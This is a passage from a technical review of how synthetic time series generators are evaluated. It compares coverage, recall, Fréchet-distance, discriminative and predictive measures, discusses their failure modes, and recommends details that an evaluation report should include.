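Context-FID uses a trained encoder to turn each series into a vector. It then computes the mean and covariance of the real vectors and of the generated ones, and measures the Fréchet distance between the two bell curves with those means and covariances. In one dimension, this is

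(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If the encoder returned only the starting level in the random-walk example, the real data would have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, ignoring variation within the groups. The generated data would have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0. The score would be 0.08² + 0.16² = 0.032. A generator that covered both groups but started every window 0.18 too high would also score 0.032, so the score can't distinguish a generator that misses a fifth of the data from one that misses none.

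DMD-GEN, the measure by Abbahaddou and Aboussalah, compares how series change over time:

1. For each series, find the matrix A that best predicts each time step from the one before, so that xₜ₊₁ ≈ Axₜ.
2. Take the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are patterns across the features that dominate the series.
3. For each pair of a real and a generated series, measure the angles between the spaces that these patterns span.
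4. Find the cheapest way to match the real series to the generated ones, where larger angles cost more, and report the average cost over several batches.

DMD-GEN is sensitive to a shortage of one group because it matches real series with generated ones. If half of the real series belong to a group but only a tenth of the generated ones do, most of the real series in that group have to be matched with generated series of another kind. The matching also indicates which real series lack a good counterpart. DMD-GEN doesn't require training a network.

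The size of a DMD-GEN score has no fixed meaning, though. For TimeGAN, Abbahaddou and Aboussalah report 0.73 on stock prices and 44.57 on a dataset with 28 features, and neither number can be converted into a share of the data covered. DMD-GEN also needs several features. With only one, A is a single number and the space in step 3 is the same line for every series, so all the angles are zero and the random-walk generator would get a perfect score.

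Images can also score well on a distance such as FID while covering the data poorly. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that random samples of 10,000 real photographs, each less than 1% of the ImageNet training set, had an FID of 4.13 against the full set. They note that such a score would normally count as very strong. However, a random sample still includes nearly all of the 1,000 classes, so this result is a better warning about memorised samples than about missing classes.

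### Do these measures pass basic tests?

Räisä and colleagues argue that all current fidelity and diversity measures are flawed. They tested six measures of each kind on simple artificial distributions where the right behaviour is known. They marked each measure pass or fail 30 times, sometimes on whether the score moved in the right direction and sometimes on whether it came close to 0 or 1 when it should.

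Among the diversity measures, coverage and a variant called recall cover did best, each passing 13 of 30 tests. Improved recall and integrated β-recall each passed 9. The best fidelity measure, density, passed 18. It counts how many of the balls drawn around real samples contain each generated sample.

The results for mode dropping are the most relevant here. These are the verdicts on whether each measure reacted correctly as nine of the ten modes disappeared:

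| Measure | Modes disappear one by one | Modes become rarer together |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | pass | pass |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass |
| Improved recall | pass | fail |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail |
| Recall cover | fail | pass |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail |

Integrated β-recall failed both tests, even though it had worked in its designers' own digit-dropping test. A measure that works in one experiment may therefore not work on slightly different data.

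Other failures matter for time series too. In one test, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others. Every measure failed, probably because the identical dimensions dominate the distances. The measures could also miss a group of series that differs from the rest in a single feature or for only a few time steps. In another test, two distributions overlapped by exactly 20%, and no measure gave a value close to 0.2.

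Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can show which of several generators is better, but not whether any of them is good in absolute terms. They acknowledge that an imperfect measure can still be useful and that not every test matters for every purpose. That seems right for the coverage measure, which passed all four verdicts on disappearing modes and whose 17 failures include tests of rounded values and unusual shapes. They left out curves, which they consider harder to interpret, so their conclusion doesn't extend to the precision–recall curves above.

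Vashist and colleagues criticise the balls because they can extend far beyond the data. In their example, the real points form one pentagon and the generated points form a clearly different one, yet with k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all 1, and the Fréchet distance is 0. This is an extreme case because there are so few points. In a larger test, they added increasing noise to encoded versions of 5,000 images, and precision, recall and coverage all stayed at 0.99 or above. That is a serious failure for precision, but less clearly one for coverage, because every real image still had its own distorted copy in the generated set.

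One proposal is to drop the balls and report average distances. The coverage part is the average distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one, which is 0.15 in the example with five levels. The individual distances are informative, since they are 0.37 and 0.35 for the two low windows and 0.01 for the others. But the average depends on the units and doesn't give the share of the data that is missing. Like coverage, it is also insensitive to rare groups. A single generated level of 0.31 would reduce the average to 0.01.

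### Repaired measures

Salvy and colleagues responded to Räisä and colleagues with a measure called *Clipped Coverage*. It counts the generated samples in each real sample's ball and divides by k, rather than only checking whether there are any. Each ball can contribute at most 1, so a surplus in one region can't make up for a shortage in another. A final correction makes the score fall linearly as useless samples replace good ones, so a score of 0.8 means that the generated data cover P as well as a set of 80% real samples and 20% noise.

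Clipped Coverage passed 14 of the 30 tests by Räisä and colleagues, only one more than ordinary coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures. In two cases, the scores were 0.947 and 0.941, while the test required at least 0.95. In another, Clipped Coverage fell when the generator produced modes that aren't in the real data. They argue that it should fall, because spreading a fixed number of samples over more modes leaves fewer for the real ones.

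They also added a small group of truck images to the real data but not to the generated data. The score fell as the group grew, even though the group made up only about 0.1% of the real data. Missing that many images should lower the score by only about 0.001. In another experiment, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of just under 0.01, even with 50,000 images. A drop of 0.001 can show up in a controlled comparison, but it would be too small to notice in the score of an actual generator.

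*CADMA* solves the problem of rare groups by pairing samples. Each generated sample can cover only one real sample, and only if it lies in that sample's ball. The score is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real samples. When the generated levels are 0.31, 0.67, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.74, ordinary coverage is 1, but the paired score is 4/5 because 0.31 can pair with only one of the two low windows. The real and generated samples also share 4/5 of their probability, with one fifth in the low group and three fifths in the high one. The 0.2 difference between the scores is the share of the real data that has generated neighbours but too few of them.

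In four tests with known answers, two on artificial data and two on images, the average errors were:

| Measure | Average error |
|---|---|
| *CADMA* | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
| Recall cover | 0.093 |
| Coverage | 0.209 |
| Improved recall | 0.213 |
| β-recall | 0.355 |

The gap between the first two is small, and Clipped Coverage was slightly better in one of the four tests. The gap between these two and the older measures is larger and more convincing, because both new measures count samples instead of checking whether any are present. The tests changed the proportions of modes or replaced samples with outliers, and the new measure is built to detect these changes. Its default of k = 70 suits large datasets better than small ones, because in a group with fewer than 71 real samples, the balls would reach outside the group. Capping the radius reduces this problem.

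Most of the evidence for the repaired measures comes from images. For time series, Salvy and colleagues report one small test, in which the real series were pure noise and the generated ones also contained a wave. Clipped Coverage fell as the wave grew stronger, though the decline was somewhat unstable with 5,000 series in each set. The test examined how the measure responds to unrealistic samples rather than to missing groups.

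### The choice of embedding

All these measures depend on distances between vectors, so the embedding determines which series count as neighbours. Stenger and colleagues compared three embeddings for time series: TS2Vec, a trained network; Catch22, a set of summary features; and a method that joins all the values into one vector. They applied each measure to the same altered data with two different embeddings and computed the average percentage difference between the scores.

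The same data can receive very different scores depending on the embedding. The paper's text reports a difference of more than 100% in 59 of 61 cases, and of more than 1,000% in 51. Its table has 69 entries, 61 of them above 100%, but this discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

The percentages exaggerate the problem for measures that run from 0 to 1. Such a score can rise by more than 1,000% only if it starts below 0.09, so data with almost no coverage probably account for much of the average. The correlations are more informative, because they indicate whether two embeddings agree about which data are worse:

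| Measure | Correlations between pairs of embeddings |
|---|---|
| β-recall | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Coverage | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Improved recall | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Context-FID | 0.00 to 0.92 |

Coverage scores from different embeddings therefore rank generators moderately consistently, but their values differ. For Context-FID, the scores from two of the three pairs of embeddings are practically uncorrelated. Stenger and colleagues recommend always using the same embedding to compare generators. That makes the ranking fair, but the scores can still be wrong, since an embedding that ignores the missing group could inflate the scores of all the generators.

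A coverage score computed in an embedding can look reassuring even when the generated songs leave out every genre in the real set. Salvy and colleagues split a collection of songs into "real" and "generated" halves. Clipped Coverage was 0.998 with a random split, and fell only to 0.875 when they split the songs by genre so that each genre was in only one half. They explain that many songs belong to several genres, although the split used only one genre per song. The embedding may also place different genres close together.

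### Numbers and plots together

A coverage number has some advantages over a plot. It uses all the dimensions of the embedding instead of two, it doesn't depend on the viewer's judgment, and the evaluator can recompute it on new samples to see how much it varies. But the evaluator can't tell from the number alone which series are missing, and a low score can have causes other than missing groups. On a standard set of small photographs, the best generators that Salvy and colleagues tested had a Clipped Coverage of only about 0.4, but those generators probably didn't leave out 60% of the kinds of picture in the set.

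A number and a plot work best together, because most of these measures give a result for each real sample before averaging. The evaluator can colour the real points in a PCA or t-SNE plot by whether their nearest-neighbour balls contain a generated sample, or by the classifier's output. Suppose coverage is 0.79 with k = 5. If the uncovered points form one cluster, the generator has probably dropped a mode, and the evaluator can look up the series in that cluster. If they are scattered among covered points, the generator is more likely to be producing slightly inaccurate samples everywhere. A few scattered uncovered points are normal, since even a perfect generator leaves about 3% of the real samples uncovered at k = 5.

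## How do published evaluations combine these checks, and what should one report?

Most recent papers on time series generation report the discriminative and predictive scores and show a plot. Many add Context-FID and a *correlational score*, which compares the correlations between features in real and generated data. *Functional MRI Time Series Generation via Wavelet-Based Image Transform* (2026) calls these four scores the standard metrics, and Poinsignon and colleagues use the same four. None of the four scores estimates coverage or tests for copies of the training data, so the plots are usually the only coverage check.

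### How much do the plots count?

*Stage-Diff* (2025) and *Effective Series Decomposition and Components Learning for Time Series Generation* (2025) list plots first among their evaluation methods. Zhang and colleagues judge generation by the two scores alone, although some of their models had only five series to learn from. A coverage check would have been especially useful for those models, because five series can hardly represent every regime in the data.

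*TIMED* compares six generators by discriminative and predictive scores and uses t-SNE and PCA plots to support the result. On the Energy dataset, it ranks AVATAR, an earlier generator, second to the new model based on the plots. AVATAR is also second by predictive score (0.122, against 0.144 for the DiffTime model), but DiffTime is second by discriminative score (0.151, against 0.168 for AVATAR). That disagreement means little, because DiffTime's discriminative score has a standard deviation of 0.08 over four repeats.

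*Closing the Loop*, a study of generators that learn from incomplete series, ranks methods by the four scores, mainly the discriminative score, and uses t-SNE and density plots only as a check. The plots can show, for example, that a generated distribution is too narrow even when the discriminative score is moderate.

This check can reveal differences between generators that discriminative scores miss, as one of the paper's own results shows. With 70% of the time steps deleted from the Stocks training data, the discriminative score was 0.007 for the new method and 0.010 for a competitor, ImagenI2R. Both are about as low as a perfect generator would score by chance. But in the plots at this setting, ImagenI2R's output looks more concentrated and slightly biased. On Stocks, the distance between its density curve and the real one is 0.047, compared with 0.0065 for the new method.

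The plots had more influence in *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications*. Pau Esteve and Massimiliano Zanin concluded from the plots that TimeVAE and TimeGAN fell short, and only then ran a classifier and looked for copies. They point out that copies would get an excellent discriminative score but be useless. A third generator, a simplified genetic algorithm, did well on both checks because its series were hard to tell from real ones and had low correlations with the originals.

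### What do the benchmark libraries measure?

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *TSGBench*, compared ten generators on ten datasets with twelve measures. *GenTS* covers more than 25 models and also tests forecasting and the filling of gaps. For newly generated series, the two papers list these checks:

| Kind of check | Ang and colleagues | *GenTS* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | discriminative score, predictive score, Context-FID | the same three |
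| Statistics | histograms, autocorrelation, skewness, kurtosis | Wasserstein distance |
| Distances between pairs of series | Euclidean distance, dynamic time warping | none |
| Plots | t-SNE, density plot | t-SNE |
| Speed | training time | training and sampling time |
| Coverage measure | none | none |
| Test for copies | none | none |

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to coincide with the real ones. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two series in time to align them, then compares them.

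Ang and colleagues rank the generators by ten of their twelve measures, including training time but leaving out both plots. This omission can hide missing modes. On DLG, a small traffic dataset with two modes, the plots showed that COSCI-GAN, a GAN designed to preserve relations between features, struggled to capture both. COSCI-GAN is still in the top group of the overall ranking and among the leaders on the measures that use trained networks. These rankings combine ten datasets, so they don't show that it scored well on DLG. But a user with similar data would learn about the problem only from the plots.

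Ang and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the discriminative and predictive scores. Training is unstable, architectures vary, and windows of 24 steps may be too short to contain a full period. To test the scores, they compared 10,000 simulated series with an exact copy and then with a fresh sample from the same formula. For 24 steps, the discriminative scores were 0.006 for the copy and 0.009 for the fresh sample. For 125 steps, they were 0.010 and 0.003.

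All four scores are about what chance would produce, since a perfect generator would average about 0.006 with a fifth of the data held out. The order of the scores therefore means nothing, although Ang and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that a fresh sample can score better than an exact copy. The scores are more useful as an estimate of the lowest score the test can measure.

The same experiment shows a more serious problem with Euclidean distance, which Ang and colleagues propose as a more reliable alternative. This measure pairs each real series with a generated one and averages the distances between them. A fresh sample is as good as any generator could be, yet its distance was 0.653 for 24 steps, and only the exact copy scored 0.

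Euclidean distance, for which lower is meant to be better, can even improve when a generator drops a mode. In the random-walk example, 32% of the random pairs for a perfect generator would combine a high window with a low one, and the average distance would be about 0.78. If the generator never produced low windows, only 20% of the pairs would be mixed, and the average would fall to about 0.58.

Which generator ranks first can also depend on the headline measure. On simulated spirals in *GenTS*, a plain diffusion model has by far the best discriminative score, at 0.075, while TimeVQVAE scores 0.239. But TimeVQVAE has the better Context-FID (0.974 against 1.721) and Wasserstein distance (0.139 against 0.286).

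In a much broader evaluation, Varshavskiy and colleagues test 30 methods for generating long series on nine datasets with ten seeds. They use 83 measures of similarity to compare the generated data with training data, validation data and data from a later period. They also compare models trained on generated data with models trained on real data on 14 tasks, and measure memorisation separately. Before the main run, they fixed the statistical analysis, including how large a difference must be to matter.

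This caution makes the ranking much less decisive. Of the 24 ranked methods, 15 are in the top tier, meaning the analysis did not show them to be worse than the leader. The eleven highest-ranked methods all use software from the company behind the benchmark, and a replication on different hardware did not include them.

### How to read combinations of results

A "good" score here is one close to the value for real data, not just better than a competitor's.

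| Results | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores good, some real points uncovered | A missing or rare group, or a gap created by the plotting method | Plot real data against real data, look up the uncovered series, and count both kinds of series in that region on new samples |
| Both scores good, full overlap | A sound generator, memorised training data, or a gap too small to see | Compare near-duplicates of training and held-out data, then test whether the plot reveals a group removed on purpose |
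| Discriminative score poor, full overlap | An artefact, or a difference that the plot hides | Find the time steps and features that the classifier relies on, and plot more components |
| Predictive score good, discriminative score poor | The right next-step behaviour with other faults, possibly including missing groups, or an uninformative forecasting task | Compare the forecaster with a constant forecast, and calculate the classifier's accuracy on real and generated series separately |
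| Discriminative score good, predictive score poor | A weak classifier, a forecaster that failed to train, or a missing group that the forecaster can't handle | Retrain both networks and calculate the forecast error for each group |

A memorisation rate means little without the same rate for held-out real images. *M3-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating generated radiology images, reports fidelity, memorisation and coverage as three separate results. Its memorisation rate is the share of generated images whose distance to the nearest real image is less than the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. The paper describes such images as highly likely to be near-duplicates. But about half of all real images are also that close to another real image, so a perfect generator that copied nothing would have a memorisation rate of about 50%.

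The predictive score needs two baselines. On Physionet, a set of medical records, the six models in *GenTS* have discriminative scores of 0.496 to 0.500, so the classifier correctly labelled almost every series as real or generated. Their predictive scores range from 0.146 to 0.200. Without the real-data baseline, a reader can't tell whether 0.146 is good.

*ConTSG-Bench* (2026) handles this for classification with a *drop rate*:

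drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with generated data − accuracy of guessing)/(accuracy with real data − accuracy of guessing).

If a classifier reaches 90% accuracy when trained on real data and 70% when trained on generated data, and guessing gives 50%, the drop rate is 0.5. This means that training on generated data loses half of the classifier's gain over guessing. *ConTSG-Bench* found that fidelity measures alone could not reliably predict this loss.

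The same idea works for forecasting if the evaluator also reports the error of a constant forecast. On Energy, where the usual target is probably random noise, the two baselines would be about equal, which would show that a forecaster has nothing to learn from the generated data on this task.

### A complete report on the random-walk example

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 independent real windows, trains the generator on 5,000 of them and keeps the rest for evaluation. The generator, which never produces the low group, makes 5,000 windows. The classifier trains on 80% of the evaluation windows and 80% of the generated ones, which leaves 1,000 of each for testing. With well-trained networks, the expected results are:

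| Check | Generated data | Real data in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 0.10 | about 0.01 |
| Real test windows recognised | 20% | no better than chance |
| Generated test windows recognised | 100% | no better than chance |
| Predictive score | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| PCA plot with 1,000 windows of each kind | about 200 real points in a separate, uncovered cloud | no gap |
| Highest recall on the precision–recall curve | about 0.8 | 1 |
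| Coverage with five neighbours | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Test windows that start near 0.3 | about 200 real, 0 generated | about 200 in each set |
| Near-duplicates | no more of training windows than of held-out ones | the same |

A constant forecast would have an error of about 0.10, so the forecaster has clearly learned something from the generated data.

The evaluator could summarise the results as follows. The generator reproduces the windows that start near 0.7 but makes few or none of those that start near 0.3, which are about 20% of the real data. None of the 1,000 generated test windows start near 0.3, so such windows probably make up less than 0.3% of the generator's output. The missing 20% accounts for the whole discriminative score of 0.10, so the score gives no evidence of another fault. The generated data are suitable for training this kind of next-step forecaster, but not for estimating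 the average starting level.

The report should name the recall measure it uses. According to *M3-Score*, traditional recall can rise as the generated data become less diverse, because the balls around the generated samples grow. Räisä and colleagues found flaws in every current measure of this kind, so the direct count of low windows is stronger evidence than either 0.8 or 0.79.

### Details that readers need

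- **The data.** A report should give the version of the dataset, the features, the window length, the scaling and how much the windows overlap. *TIMED* uses five features from Energy instead of the usual 28, and its Stocks data run to 2022 instead of 2019. TimeGAN's discriminative score on Stocks is 0.194 there and 0.102 in the original paper, but the data are not the same.
- **The size of each set.** Readers need the number of real and generated windows used to train the classifier and to test it, because the test size determines how small a difference the score can detect.
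- **The networks and formulas.** Esteve and Zanin use "discriminative score" for the accuracy itself, so 0.5 is the best value in their paper and the worst in most others. *Effective Series Decomposition and Components Learning for Time Series Generation* describes a predictive score of 0 as perfect and 0.5 as failure, but an average forecast error has no such fixed scale.
- **What the repeats vary.** De Marco and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of ten runs of each test. Repeating only the test shows how unstable the classifier or forecaster is. To find out whether the generator drops the same group every time, the evaluator has to train the generator again with different seeds.
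- **How the researchers chose the final generator.** For its own method, *Closing the Loop* reports the lowest scores reached during training. The lowest of many noisy scores is usually better than the same generator would get in a new test. Choosing the generator with one set of samples and scoring it with another avoids this bias.
- **The baselines.** These include the scores for real data and the source of any competitor's score. De Marco and colleagues took the competitors' scores from other papers, whose test procedures may have differed.
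- **The plot settings.** Readers need the number of points, the random seed, the perplexity for t-SNE or the explained variance for PCA, and how the evaluator combined the features.
- **The coverage settings.** A coverage value depends on the embedding and the number of neighbours, and the value for held-out real data shows what a perfect generator would get.
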